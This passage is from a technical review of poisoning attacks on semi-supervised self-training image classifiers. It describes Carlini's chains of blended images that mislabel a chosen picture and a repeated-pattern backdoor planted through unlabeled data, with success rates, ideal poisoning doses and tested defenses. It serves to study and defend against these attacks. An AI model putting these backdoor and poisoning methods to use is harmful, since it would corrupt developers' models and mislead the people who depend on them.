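where *E* is the error rate of the pseudo-labels and *s* is the share of examples that some allowed change would turn into another class. If the wrong share is large, the bound uses 1 divided by that share in place of the expansion factor, whenever this is smaller. With 10% wrong pseudo-labels in every class, *c* = 7 and a negligible *s*, the student's error is at most 3.3%.

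The proof compares how repeating a mistake helps and hurts the student's fit to the pseudo-labels. If a fully consistent student repeats the false labels on a set *V* of size *P*(*V*), it must also be wrong on *V*'s neighbors. Together, *V* and its neighbors have size at least *cP*(*V*), and at most *E* of that can have false pseudo-labels. On the rest, at least *cP*(*V*) − *E*, the student disagrees with correct pseudo-labels. If this exceeds *P*(*V*), the student would fit the pseudo-labels better by getting *V* right, so *P*(*V*) can't be larger than *E*/(*c* − 1). The student can also be wrong on the same amount of correctly labeled data, which gives the factor of 2.

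If the ten similar frogs were an entire class, *c* would be 10 and *E* would be 10%. The bound would be 2.2%, and 2.2% of ten frogs is less than one frog, so the student would get all ten right.

Real training images are rarely this close together, but the condition concerns all images that could occur, and the network has to generalize across the gaps between training images. To test whether the condition is realistic, Wei and colleagues used pictures from a generative model, which can also produce the images in between. Their classifier got about 6% of pictures wrong, but 20% of the pictures they examined had a nearly identical neighbor that it got wrong. The neighborhood of the mistakes was therefore about three times as large as the set of mistakes itself. Self-training with consistency raised accuracy from 93.7% to 95.7% and corrected about two thirds of a selection of these misclassified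 neighbors. The closer a neighbor was to the original picture, the more often the new classifier got it right.

The theorem assumes that the student's answers rarely change even under the worst small alteration, which ordinary networks do not achieve. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) proves similar bounds under a weaker assumption, that the student gives most examples the same label as most of their neighbors. The paper also shows why the type of student matters. Suppose a crude rule labels every review containing "incredible" positive and every review containing "horrible" negative. A classifier that assigns a weight to each word can copy this rule exactly, including its mistakes. A classifier built on a pretrained model's representation of whole sentences does better than the rule, because it can't easily fit the mistakes without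 getting similar reviews wrong.

This is a concern for poisoning because a trigger is as easy to single out as the word "incredible". A student may therefore learn a false label tied to the trigger without losing accuracy on other inputs.

### Ten examples that lie apart

Now suppose ten unlabeled pictures of frogs share a trigger that survives augmentation and affects the network's features so strongly that these pictures are neighbors only of each other. At first the model is unsure about nine of them but gives the tenth a 96% probability of being a bird, so only that prediction passes the threshold.

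If the model again gives all ten pictures the same probabilities, the only loss on the group is the negative logarithm of the probability for "bird". Training therefore raises that probability toward 1, and the other nine pictures also pass the threshold.

| | Dense cluster | Group that lies apart |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels at the start | 9 "frog", 1 "bird" | 1 "bird", 9 pictures without a label |
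| Probability of "bird" with the lowest loss | 10% | 100% |
| Pseudo-labels in the next round, at a threshold of 0.8 | 10 "frog" | 10 "bird" |

Both groups start with a single false label. In the dense cluster, nine correct labels outweigh it, but in the second group it is the only label. Once all ten pictures in the second group have the false label, if the model later labeled one of them "frog", the other nine would outweigh the correction. The expansion condition fails for this second group because its neighborhood is the group itself, so *c* is 1.

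One correct human label in the group could prevent this. Xie and colleagues treat the data as a network of points, linking two inputs if augmentation can turn one into the other. Labels spread along the links, so each connected group needs at least one labeled example. If a group makes up a share *P* of the data and a developer labels *m* random examples, the chance that none of them falls in the group is (1 − *P*)^*m*. For ten pictures among 50,000, that chance is 95% with 250 labels and 45% with 4,000, but it is 100% if the pictures are added after the labeling.

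Real triggered images may not lie this far apart. A frog with a small patch in the corner still looks like a frog, and if the network relies mostly on the frog's shape, ordinary frogs will lead it to the correct label. But attackers have exploited the spread of pseudo-labels. Carlini used it to make a classifier misread one chosen image, and *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr, 2022) describes an attack that uses it to plant a backdoor.

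### Confirmation bias without an attacker

Tarvainen and Valpola use the term confirmation bias for a model that gives its own, possibly wrong, targets so much weight that it stops learning anything new. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) defines it as overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels. With 4,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images, the paper's simplest version of pseudo-labeling had an error rate of 11.4%. Training on blends of two images and their labels, which makes a network less confident, cut this to 7.2%.

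With 500 labels, blending alone left the error at 32.1%. A batch of 100 images contained only one labeled image on average, too few to correct the model's early mistakes. Arazo and colleagues therefore set a minimum number of labeled images per batch. This reduces confirmation bias if the human labels are right, but it gives more weight to any labels an attacker has corrupted.

The bias is worst at the start and when labels are few. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) found that pseudo-labels from another source, such as clustering, helped more the earlier they were added in training. Self-training can start badly even when every label is correct. Sohn and colleagues trained FixMatch with one labeled image per class, and the median accuracy was 78% when they chose very typical images but 10%, no better than chance, when they chose very unusual ones.

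Self-training has become less necessary for some image tasks. *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) found that when training starts from a large pretrained vision model, fine-tuning on the labeled images alone often matches semi-supervised methods. Combining the pseudo-labels of several different models still did better in most tests. This can cancel out mistakes that only one model makes, but not a mistake that all of them share. Error amplification remains a concern in newer work, such as *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026).

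### Self-training in the wide sense

In strict self-training, a model labels inputs it did not generate, then trains on those labels. Researchers also train models on other kinds of model output, and a false label can have a different effect in each case.

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher, which is often a different model. A language-model student may train on text sampled from the teacher (sequence distillation) or learn to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token (probability distillation). If the teacher stays fixed, the student's mistakes don't feed back into the labels. The student can still copy the teacher's mistakes, but Lang and colleagues show that it can also correct some of them.

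When a model writes synthetic text for later training, it supplies the inputs as well as the labels. A trigger reaches the next model only if it appears in the text or in the prompts that accompany it. Repeated training on such text can cause model collapse, in which common patterns become more frequent with each generation of models while rare ones disappear (Xie and Hu, 2026, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*). Collapse can happen without an attacker, and keeping enough human-made data in every round reduces it.

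Reinforcement learning can also train a model on its own answers, by making the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score comes from an independent check, such as running a program to see whether it works, a confident wrong answer earns a low score. But if the model's own answers also serve as the standard of correctness, confirmation bias can return. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) identifies wrong pseudo-labels as the main cause of collapse in this kind of training. Replacing some of them with correct answers kept training stable when the researchers chose the labels whose errors most distorted the learning signal, but training still collapsed under the other selection methods they tried.

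## Can unlabeled data make a self-training classifier misread one chosen image?

Carlini found that an attacker can make a self-training classifier misread a chosen image by adding only unlabeled images to its training set. To make the classifier mistake one particular picture of a frog for a bird, the attacker adds a series of unlabeled pictures that blend gradually from a real bird into that frog. Self-training extends the label "bird" from each picture to the next until it reaches the frog. In Carlini's main tests, this worked about two thirds of the time when the added pictures made up 0.1% of the unlabeled data.

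### Bridges between clusters

The idea comes from attacks on clustering, which sorts data into groups without labels. In single-linkage clustering, every point starts as its own group, and the program repeatedly merges the two closest groups. It measures the distance between two groups by their closest members, so adding one point halfway between those members halves the gap and may cause the groups to merge.

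Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013), in *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, credit this "bridge" to Dutrisac and Skillicorn and describe a quick way to find the most damaging places for one. On handwritten digits, bridges that made up 1% of the data split an original group across about 34 new ones, while the same number of random points had no such effect. This presumably happened because the program could change the number of groups and had to divide the data more finely to keep the bridged groups apart. Biggio, Rieck and colleagues (2014), in *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering*, attacked a program that groups malicious software by its behavior, and adding 3% poisoned samples ruined its results.

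Both attacks were meant to spoil the whole grouping and assumed an attacker who knew all the data. Carlini used a bridge to change the label of a single image.

### A chain of blended images

In the basic attack, the attacker knows one labeled image of the target class, *x*′, here a bird. Adding only the frog, *x*\*, to the unlabeled data would achieve nothing, since the model would most likely label it "frog". The attacker therefore also adds blends of the two pictures:

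$$x_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,x' + \alpha\,x^*$$

The blend is the bird at α = 0 and the frog at α = 1, and in between it looks like a double exposure. In CIFAR-10, 0.1% of the 50,000 training images is 50 images. If these were evenly spaced, no color value would change by more than about 5 of the 255 brightness levels from one image to the next. Ordinary augmentation changes a picture much more than that, so a method such as FixMatch pushes the model to give adjacent images the same label.

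Once the model has learned the labeled bird, the label spreads from blend to blend as it would through any similar unlabeled images. The human labels and the first pseudo-label are all correct. According to the theory by Wei and colleagues, the method relies on neighbors belonging to the same class, and it fails here because the chain leads through neighbors from one class to another. But their guarantee concerns the average error, which a chain of this size hardly affects. With an expansion factor of 7, the chain would raise the bound on that error by at most about 0.2 percentage points. Carlini likewise found that the poisoned models kept their normal accuracy.

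To check that the label spreads this way, Carlini recorded a FixMatch model's predictions after every epoch (one pass through the training data). At first the model gave every image in the chain about a 10% chance of belonging to the target class, the chance level for ten classes. After ten epochs it classified the labeled image at the start of the chain correctly. The label then spread along the chain in order, reaching the chosen image at around epoch 80, and by the end of training the model assigned it to every image in the chain.

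The label can also stop spreading before it reaches the chosen image. Carlini tried eleven ways of spacing the blends, and where the label stopped depended on where the blends were sparse. When few lay near the chosen image, the label typically spread to about α = 0.9 and stopped. When few lay near the labeled image, it usually failed to start spreading, but whenever it passed α = 0.25 it reached the chosen image. The best spacing placed images three times as densely at the labeled end as at the chosen end. Splitting the same number of images among several chains always did worse than using them all in one.

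### How often the attack worked

Besides CIFAR-10, Carlini used SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and STL-10, whose unlabeled images come from a slightly different mix than its labeled ones, as they might in practice. The table combines the results for the three most accurate methods, MixMatch, UDA and FixMatch, but leaves out UDA for STL-10. Each trial paired a random target image with a random wrong class.

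| Data set | Labeled images | Poisoned images at 0.1% | Success at 0.1% of unlabeled data | At 0.2% | At 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 50 | 17 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| SVHN | 40 | about 600 | 16 of 24 | 17 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| STL-10 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 of 16 | 14 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| All | | | 43 of 64 (67%) | 52 of 64 (81%) | 58 of 64 (91%) |

With the same share of images poisoned, SVHN had twelve times as many poisoned images as CIFAR-10, but the attack was no more successful. The share of poisoned images may matter more than their number in this attack, but the data sets differ in too many other ways to tell.

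Each combination of method, data set and amount of poison had only eight trials, because one FixMatch run took 20 hours on a graphics processor for CIFAR-10 and more than five days for STL-10. The attack succeeded in 7 of 8 trials against FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with 0.1% poison. This is ample evidence that the attack works, since an unpoisoned model with 5% error would rarely confuse a random image with one particular wrong class. But the attack's success rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 47% to nearly 100%. Small differences between methods also mean little. If two methods were both vulnerable 75% of the time, their scores in eight independent trials each would differ by two or more about 38% of the time. The paper's tables give two different scores for MixMatch on SVHN with 40 labels and 0.1% poison, 4 out of 8 and 6 out of 8.

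The 7 out of 8 may also be somewhat too high, because it was the best score among the eleven spacings Carlini compared in this same setting, and some of that lead could be luck. The other two data sets are a fairer test of the chosen spacing, and FixMatch's scores there were similar, at 7 and 6 out of 8.

A much larger experiment paired 40 source images, the labeled images that start a chain, with 40 chosen images and trained a model for each of the 1,600 pairs. To save time, Carlini used half the unlabeled data and a quarter of the epochs, and success fell to 51%. It ranged from 25% when the target class was "horse" to 85% for classes such as "bird". Some source images worked with almost any chosen image, while some chosen images almost never took on the wrong label. Carlini could not explain these differences. *CY 7790, Lecture 10* (Abascal and Chaudhari, 2021) records a suggestion from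 a class discussion that an image's distance from the rest of the data might matter, but nobody in the class tested it.

### Attackers with less or more knowledge

An attacker may not know any of the labeled images. Carlini first tried starting the chain from an arbitrary unlabeled picture of a bird. The two ends of the chain still received the same label, but it was usually neither "bird" nor "frog". An intermediate blend would look enough like another class, such as a cat, for the model to assign it that label with high confidence, and the label then spread in both directions along the chain.

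Carlini added more chains linking the starting picture to several other birds, to make the label "bird" more likely. With 1% of the unlabeled data poisoned, the chosen image got the intended label in 24 of 48 trials across CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and with 0.5% in 17 of 48. It was misclassified in every trial. An attacker who only wants the frog to be misclassified therefore needs no knowledge of the labeled data, although Carlini poisoned five to ten times as much of the unlabeled data in these tests as in the basic attack.

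The attack is easier when developers start from a published pretrained model. The attacker can compute a slightly altered version of the frog that this model already classifies as a bird, so the chain only has to span the small difference between the two images. This succeeded in 8 of 10 trials at a 0.1% poisoning rate.

A person skimming the data might remove the double exposures. Carlini therefore also made chains with a generative model, which changes one picture into another through steps that look more natural. With 1% of the unlabeled data poisoned this way, the attack worked in 9 of 10 trials.

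### Are more accurate methods easier to poison?

Carlini also attacked four older methods, including plain pseudo-labeling and mean teacher. With 250 labeled CIFAR-10 images and 0.2% of the unlabeled data poisoned, the attack worked more than 80% of the time on the three recent methods but rarely on the older ones, whose accuracy was only about 60%. Carlini plots accuracy against attack success and reports a clear relationship, but gives no correlation coefficient. Carlini concludes that better training methods are likely to make the problem worse.

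More accurate methods may be more vulnerable because, to reach 95% accuracy from a handful of labels, they must spread those labels far through the unlabeled data, and the attack exploits this process. The main results also suggest a link between accuracy and vulnerability. Across all doses and data sets, the attack succeeded in 67 of 72 trials against FixMatch, the most accurate method, and in 50 of 72 against MixMatch.

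However, the recent methods differ from the older ones in more than accuracy, so Carlini weakened the three recent methods until their accuracy was between 70% and 80%. They became harder to poison. But Carlini did this by using a slightly smaller network and training it for fewer steps, and a label needs time to spread along the chain. Carlini attributes the drop to 51% in the 1,600-model experiment to reduced training. The weakened models may likewise have resisted the attack because training ended too early, regardless of their accuracy. This can't easily explain the results for the older methods, since Carlini trained those to the highest accuracy they could reach.

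Carlini also suggests that the attack may happen to suit recent methods because he worked mostly with them, but considers this unlikely because the attack is so simple. However, at least the spacing of the blends was tuned on FixMatch. An attack tuned on mean teacher might work better against it, but the paper doesn't report trying one.

Accuracy that comes from additional human labels has a different effect. These are the results at 0.1% poison:

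| Data set and method | 40 labels | 250 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MixMatch | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| CIFAR-10, UDA | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| CIFAR-10, FixMatch | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| SVHN, MixMatch | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| SVHN, UDA | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| SVHN, FixMatch | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

Across all six rows, the attack's success falls from 35 of 48 trials to 26 of 48 as labels are added. Carlini attributes this to the model having less to infer when it has more labels. But most of the fall comes from MixMatch and UDA on CIFAR-10. FixMatch was as vulnerable with 4,000 labels as with 40, although the extra labels improved its accuracy.

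### Is unlabeled poison ten times as effective?

Carlini writes that this attack needs to poison 0.1% of the unlabeled data, while clean-label attacks on supervised training need to poison 1% of the labeled data to achieve the same result. The 1% figure comes from Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*. They took a network pretrained on 48,000 images and fine-tuned it on 500 more, five of them poisoned. The five images, all correctly labeled ships, surrounded the chosen frog image in feature space, so a last layer that classified all five as ships would tend to classify the frog as a ship too. This worked in more than half of the trials, even though the attacker had no access to the victim's network.

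One percent of that training set is five images and 0.1% of CIFAR-10 is 50, so the supervised attack used a tenth as many poisoned images. The victim's training was also quite different. Zhu and colleagues mostly retrained only the last layer of an already trained network, whereas Carlini's main tests trained the whole network from scratch.

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) provides a closer comparison. It reports tests of six supervised attacks on networks trained from scratch on all of CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned images (1% of the training set). The attack by Zhu and colleagues succeeded in 0.67% of trials, and the best of the six, Geiping's gradient matching, succeeded in 26%. Carlini's chains succeeded in 17 of 24 trials (71%) with a tenth as many poisoned images. Under similar training conditions, unlabeled poison therefore appears to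 have an even larger advantage than Carlini claimed.

Part of that advantage comes from looser rules. Schwarzschild and colleagues allowed each poisoned image to differ from an ordinary one by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels, so that a person would still accept its label. Carlini's basic attack has no such limit, and it puts the chosen frog into the training set. In supervised training, a person who saw that frog would label it correctly. An attacker who could add it with the label "bird" would need little else, since large networks can memorize a single wrong label. The chain gets the model to attach that label, which works only because nobody looks at the unlabeled data.

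Schwarzschild and colleagues also warn against comparing attacks by poisoning rate. When they kept the rate at 1% and changed the size of the training set, attack success varied with no consistent trend.

They also mirrored the chosen image after a feature-collision attack like that of Shafahi and colleagues, and the success rate dropped to 7%. This matters for anyone who wants to attack a physical object instead of one image file. Carlini tests only the exact image in the chain. Augmentation during self-training may make the false label more likely to persist when the image is shifted or mirrored, but it is unknown whether a new photograph of the same frog would also be classified as a bird.

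### Detecting the chain

Anyone who knows to look for the basic chain can easily find it, because every blend lies on a straight line between two images. A search for three images on one line found the poison in under ten minutes. Grouping images by pixel similarity also worked, because the poisoned images formed the largest group. But the line search fails against chains made by a generative model, and an attacker could defeat the grouping by shifting or recoloring the images.

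Carlini's main defense ignores what the images look like and examines how the model's predictions for them change during training. Let *f*ₖ(*u*) be the list of class probabilities for image *u* after epoch *k*, and let *d*ᵤ(*k*) = *f*ₖ₊₁(*u*) − *f*ₖ(*u*) be the change over the next epoch. In slightly simplified form, the defense computes for each pair of images

$$I(u,v) = \sum_k \|d_u(k) - d_v(k+1)\|^2$$

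A small value means that *v*'s predictions repeat *u*'s changes one epoch later. If the probability of "bird" rises by 30 percentage points for one blend and by the same amount for the next blend an epoch later, this adds almost nothing to the sum. Predictions for an ordinary picture of a bird are influenced by many other pictures at once and don't follow those for any one picture so closely. The defense averages the five smallest values for each image and removes the images with the lowest averages.

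In a FixMatch run on CIFAR-10 with 0.2% poison, ordinary images averaged about 0.02, while every poisoned image was below 0.0002. The two groups did not overlap in any task Carlini tried. When an attack had failed to change the chosen image's label, the defense still caught all the poison, but it also flagged about 0.1% of the clean images, roughly 50 in CIFAR-10. The clean images that came closest to being flagged were near-duplicates of one another, and removing a few of them doesn't reduce accuracy.

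The defense requires the developer to train twice, once to find the poison and once without it. It also compares every image with every other, which takes 2.5 billion comparisons for CIFAR-10. This number grows with the square of the data set's size, so a web-scale collection would need some shortcut. The tests used only chains whose maker had not tried to evade the defense, and Carlini expects future attacks to defeat it. Evading it might weaken the attack, however. If many ordinary pictures influenced the label the model gave a blend, the blend would look less suspicious, but those pictures could also pull it back to its proper label.

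### Later attempts

Later work has more often extended the idea than repeated the experiment. A small programming project, *Poisoning unlabeled Dataset for Semi Supervised Learning*, used blended images to try to make an older type of semi-supervised network read handwritten 4s in general as 9s, rather than change the label of one image. With 1% poison, the share of 4s misread as 9s rose only from 2.7% to 3.1%. With 3%, it rose to 47.6%, but overall accuracy fell from 95% to 89%, which a developer would probably notice. *A Manifold Consistency Interpolation Method of Poisoning Attacks Against Semi-Supervised Model* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposed another attack based on interpolation.

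Carlini also predicted that self-supervised learning, which starts without labels, would be similarly vulnerable. *PoisonedEncoder* (2022) describes such an attack on contrastive learning, a kind of self-supervised learning that trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of the same image. Developers then use those features to build classifiers for various tasks. By poisoning only the unlabeled images, an attacker can make several of these classifiers misread chosen, unaltered inputs at the same time. Carlini's paper does not cover backdoors, but Shejwalkar and colleagues later planted them through unlabeled data without building a chain.

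## Can unlabeled data plant a trigger in a self-training classifier?

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a self-training classifier by adding only unlabeled images, although attacks that work well on supervised training mostly fail. Carlini's chain of blended pictures changed how the classifier labeled one picture that was itself in the training data. A backdoor has to work on any new picture that carries the trigger. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that self-training resisted all the existing backdoor attacks they tried, then designed one that succeeded on more than 80% of triggered images in most of their tests.

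### Attacks that self-training resists

The experiments covered five methods on CIFAR-10: MixMatch, UDA, FixMatch, ReMixMatch and FlexMatch. ReMixMatch adds strong augmentation to MixMatch and corrects predictions that favor some classes too much. FlexMatch is FixMatch with a confidence threshold that varies by class. The attacker could poison 100 unlabeled images (0.2% of the training set) but no labeled ones.

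Only one of the attacks, DeHiB, was made for semi-supervised learning. Yan, Li and colleagues (2021) reported in *DeHiB* that it worked on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set of images with 100 classes. The attacker takes pictures from various classes, adds an adversarial perturbation that makes a classifier assign them to the target class, and then adds the trigger. If the target class is "bird" and the perturbation also works on the victim's model, the model labels a frog picture containing the trigger "bird", which gives the attacker a dirty-label example without changing any labels.

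The other attacks come from supervised learning and poison only pictures of the target class. A clean-label version of Gu and colleagues' attack adds a few small bright squares to the pictures. The label-consistent attack by Turner and colleagues also makes the pictures hard to recognize. Narcissus adds a trigger pattern calculated to raise a classifier's confidence in the target class.

| Attack | FixMatch | FlexMatch | UDA | MixMatch | ReMixMatch |
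|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeHiB with the victim's labeled data | 35.8% | 16.9% | 21.2% | 22.0% | 10.9% |
| DeHiB without it | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Small squares | 10.2% | 9.1% | 5.1% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| Label-consistent | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Narcissus | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 0.0% |

DeHiB was the most successful, but only for an attacker who had the victim's labeled images. When the attacker instead calculated the perturbation on an equally large random sample of labeled CIFAR-10 images, success fell to about 1%. Poisoning 10% of the training set didn't help.

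### How poisoned images lose their label or their trigger

In supervised training, a poisoned image keeps its label even when the image is altered, but in self-training the model assigns the label, and it usually doesn't give DeHiB's images the target label. Cropping, shifting or recoloring an image destroys the effect of its adversarial perturbation, so the model labels a triggered frog "frog". If the poisoned images come evenly from ten classes and all get their true labels, only a tenth of them connect the trigger with the target class, so the trigger doesn't help predict the class. Shejwalkar and colleagues saw ordinary dirty-label triggers fail for the same reason. Feng and Li (2023), in *Trojaning semi-supervised learning model via poisoning wild images on the web*, also found that such poisoning fails because the training method corrects the labels.

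The small squares fail for a different reason. They are placed on real pictures of the target class, so the model labels those pictures correctly, but strong augmentation often cuts out or covers the squares. In a supervised test with half of the target class poisoned, the squares worked 83% of the time under ordinary training and never under strong augmentation.

Augmentation can't be the only reason, though. MixMatch uses only light augmentation, yet the squares succeeded against it 9% of the time in one set of CIFAR-10 tests and 15% in another. Turner and colleagues had already found that a small trigger on easily recognized pictures has little effect in supervised training.

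Narcissus failed only when the model had to assign the labels, because the poisoned pictures didn't get the target label. In supervised training it succeeded 99.5% of the time despite strong augmentation, so augmentation doesn't destroy its trigger. The labeling failure is surprising, because the poisoned pictures do show the target class and the added pattern is meant to make them more convincing examples of it. Shejwalkar and colleagues report that the pattern is so sensitive to noise that the pictures don't get the target label even under light augmentation. Another of their experiments supports this explanation, since adding the Narcissus pattern to a trigger that worked well alone made the attack fail.

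The label-consistent attack has a similar problem. It deliberately makes images of birds hard for a network to recognize, so a network that chooses its own labels may not label them "bird".

### A trigger on images the model labels correctly

The attack by Shejwalkar and colleagues avoids both problems. The attacker takes ordinary pictures of the target class, adds a faint pattern that repeats across the whole picture, and puts them among the unlabeled data. Any crop of the picture therefore still contains the pattern. Patterns that covered the whole picture without repeating did not work.

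The model first learns what a horse looks like from the clean labeled images. It then recognizes the poisoned horses by their horse features and gives them the pseudo-label "horse", which is correct, so self-training has no wrong label to fix. From then on, it trains on a group of images that all have the same label and the same pattern. The pattern is a much simpler clue than the shape of a horse, so the model learns it as a shortcut.

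The attacker needs some pictures of the target class, which are easy to find, but doesn't need the labeled data or the network's architecture. Shejwalkar and colleagues say this attacker has no knowledge of the victim's training, which slightly understates what the attacker knows. They assume elsewhere that the attacker knows which semi-supervised method the victim uses, and they varied the strength of the trigger by method and data set. They also chose the pattern after trying several others. An attacker who had to guess the method, trigger strength and pattern might do less well.

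The table shows the attack success rate with 0.2% of the whole training set poisoned, except for UDA on CIFAR-10, where 0.1% was enough.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 96.8% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 92.8% |
| ReMixMatch | 84.3% | 51.1% | 82.2% | 97.1% |
| UDA | 81.5% | 95.5% | 57.1% | not tested |
| FixMatch | 88.1% | 97.1% | 92.4% | 91.8% |
| FlexMatch | 87.9% | 50.1% | 49.8% | not tested |

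The rate was above 80% in 14 of the 18 combinations and between 49% and 58% in the other four. Clean accuracy never fell by more than 1.5 percentage points. Accuracy on the target class, where a careful developer might notice a change, fell by at most 3 points. The CIFAR-100 figures come from single runs. The same share of the whole dataset is also a larger share of each class in CIFAR-100, where 100 images make up 20% of a class, compared with 2% in CIFAR-10.

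A later replication suggests that most of the exceptions were not actually resistant to the attack. Lee, Kao and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning*, ran the same attack before testing their defense. This time it succeeded against FlexMatch 99% of the time on SVHN and almost 100% on STL-10, and against UDA 96% of the time on STL-10. Only ReMixMatch on SVHN stayed at 50%. The training code or trigger settings may explain the difference from the earlier results.

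A less visible trigger also works. In *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested one that changes the image's frequencies, the coarse and fine variations in brightness that make up a picture. It succeeded 90% of the time against FixMatch on CIFAR-10. They also cite a 2022 study by Connor and Emanuele as evidence that almost all current semi-supervised methods are vulnerable to specially designed clean-label backdoors.

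### Tests of the explanation

If this account is right, the pseudo-labels should come before the backdoor. Shejwalkar and colleagues tracked both during training, with horses as the target class. As FixMatch labeled more of the poisoned images "horse", the attack success rate rose too, after some delay. ReMixMatch's predictions on the poisoned images had low confidence at first, and the backdoor appeared only after it was labeling them "horse" with high confidence. This order fits the explanation, but it is weak evidence on its own because many things improve during training.

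Comparing target classes is more informative. FixMatch correctly classified only 72% of the images in one CIFAR-10 class and 65% in another, so fewer of the poisoned images in those classes got the right label, and the attack was weaker. But the attack also succeeded only about 65% of the time on two other classes that the model recognized well. The researchers suspect that these classes are so easy that the model can learn them without relying on the trigger. That may be true, but if a class can weaken the attack by being either too hard or too easy, almost any result fits the explanation unless someone measures difficulty separately.

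Wang and colleagues provide better evidence that the trigger competes with natural features. They trained two models on the same poisoned CIFAR-10 data, one from scratch and one pretrained on clean ImageNet images. The pretrained model was much less vulnerable, especially during the first 100,000 training steps. A model that already has good features for recognizing horses gains less from using the trigger as a shortcut. Since many developers now start from a pretrained vision model, the published attack success rates may overstate the danger to them if the pretraining data were clean.

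Attackers who control the labels usually do better with more poison, but here both very small and very large amounts worked badly. Among poisoning rates from 0.1% to 0.5% of the training set, the attack's success rate was reliably above 60% only between 0.2% and 0.4%. With too few poisoned images, nearly all of them got the target label, but they weren't enough to teach the model the trigger. With too many, some got labels that were neither correct nor what the attacker wanted, so the trigger was no longer tied to a single class.

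The paper doesn't explain where these stray labels come from. Perhaps a large number of images with the same pattern start to form their own group, like the ten triggered frogs that lay apart from the other frogs. An early mistake on one image could then spread through the group, this time to the attacker's disadvantage.

Adding human labels did not reliably protect the model. The attack's success rate stayed above 70% for every number of labeled images tested, and for FixMatch it was almost always above 90%. As the number of labels grew, the success rate fell and then rose on CIFAR-10, but rose and then fell on SVHN. More labels make the model better at recognizing natural features, which should weaken the trigger, but they also make it better at labeling the poisoned images.

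Attempts to improve the attack show how much it depends on those labels. Adding several copies of each poisoned image, with the total held at 0.2%, raised the success rate against UDA from 81.5% to 84.3%, but the benefit depended on finding the right number of copies. Another attempt used Carlini's idea to make a series of ten images from each source picture, with the trigger growing stronger along the series. The label spread along the series as planned, but the success rate was low, probably because the trigger was too faint in many of the images for the model to learn from them.

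### Is self-training more vulnerable than supervised training?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that poisoning is a much more severe problem in semi-supervised learning. This is convincing as a point about access, since nobody inspects the unlabeled images. It is less convincing as a point about how easily the model learns the backdoor. In their own supervised tests, where the poisoned images came with correct labels, the same trigger at the same 0.2% dose worked at least as well on CIFAR-10:

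| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 99.8% | 96.8% |
| Supervised with strong augmentation | 88.9% | 80.2% |
| FixMatch | 88.1% | 91.8% |

On CIFAR-10, strong augmentation explains the whole difference in vulnerability between ordinary supervised training and FixMatch. On CIFAR-100, FixMatch was more vulnerable than supervised training with strong augmentation but less vulnerable than supervised training without it. The trigger also appears to matter more than the source of the labels. In supervised training, attacks using the repeated pattern almost always succeeded with 100 poisoned pictures, whereas Turner and colleagues found that small corner patches on otherwise unaltered pictures mostly failed even with 1,250 poisoned pictures.

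Self-training also rules out some attacks that work in supervised training. The success rate of the Narcissus attack dropped from nearly 100% under supervised training to nearly zero under self-training. An attacker can't label a picture of a frog "bird" either, because the poisoned data has no labels. Attackers therefore have fewer attacks to choose from, but can deliver them much more easily.

The successful attack still depends on correct labels, because the model must first learn to recognize the target class. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) considers training without labels, in which a network learns features from augmented images and sorts the images into groups. The attacker can again add only a small share of unlabeled images, and relies on the poisoned features carrying over from one model to another. This kind of training is related to self-training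 but lacks the labeled images that FixMatch's pseudo-labels depend on.

### Removing the backdoor with general defenses

A developer who doesn't trust the unlabeled data could try defenses made for supervised learning. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested five:

- **Fine-tuning** continues training on clean labeled images.
- **Fine-pruning** first removes neurons that clean images don't activate, then fine-tunes.
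- **Neural attention distillation** fine-tunes a copy of the model and trains the original to match the copy's internal responses.
- **Strip** checks inputs during use, and flags an image if the model's answer stays the same when the image is heavily altered.
- **Anti-backdoor learning** looks for training examples whose loss falls suspiciously fast, then trains the model to get them wrong.

Without a defense, the attack succeeded 88.1% of the time against FixMatch on CIFAR-10. The success rate was 81.5% with fine-tuning, 82.6% with fine-pruning and 89.3% with anti-backdoor learning. Attention distillation lowered it the most, to 64.0%, but also cut clean accuracy from 93.5% to 88.4%. On SVHN, the attack against FixMatch still succeeded at least 92% of the time with each of the four defenses.

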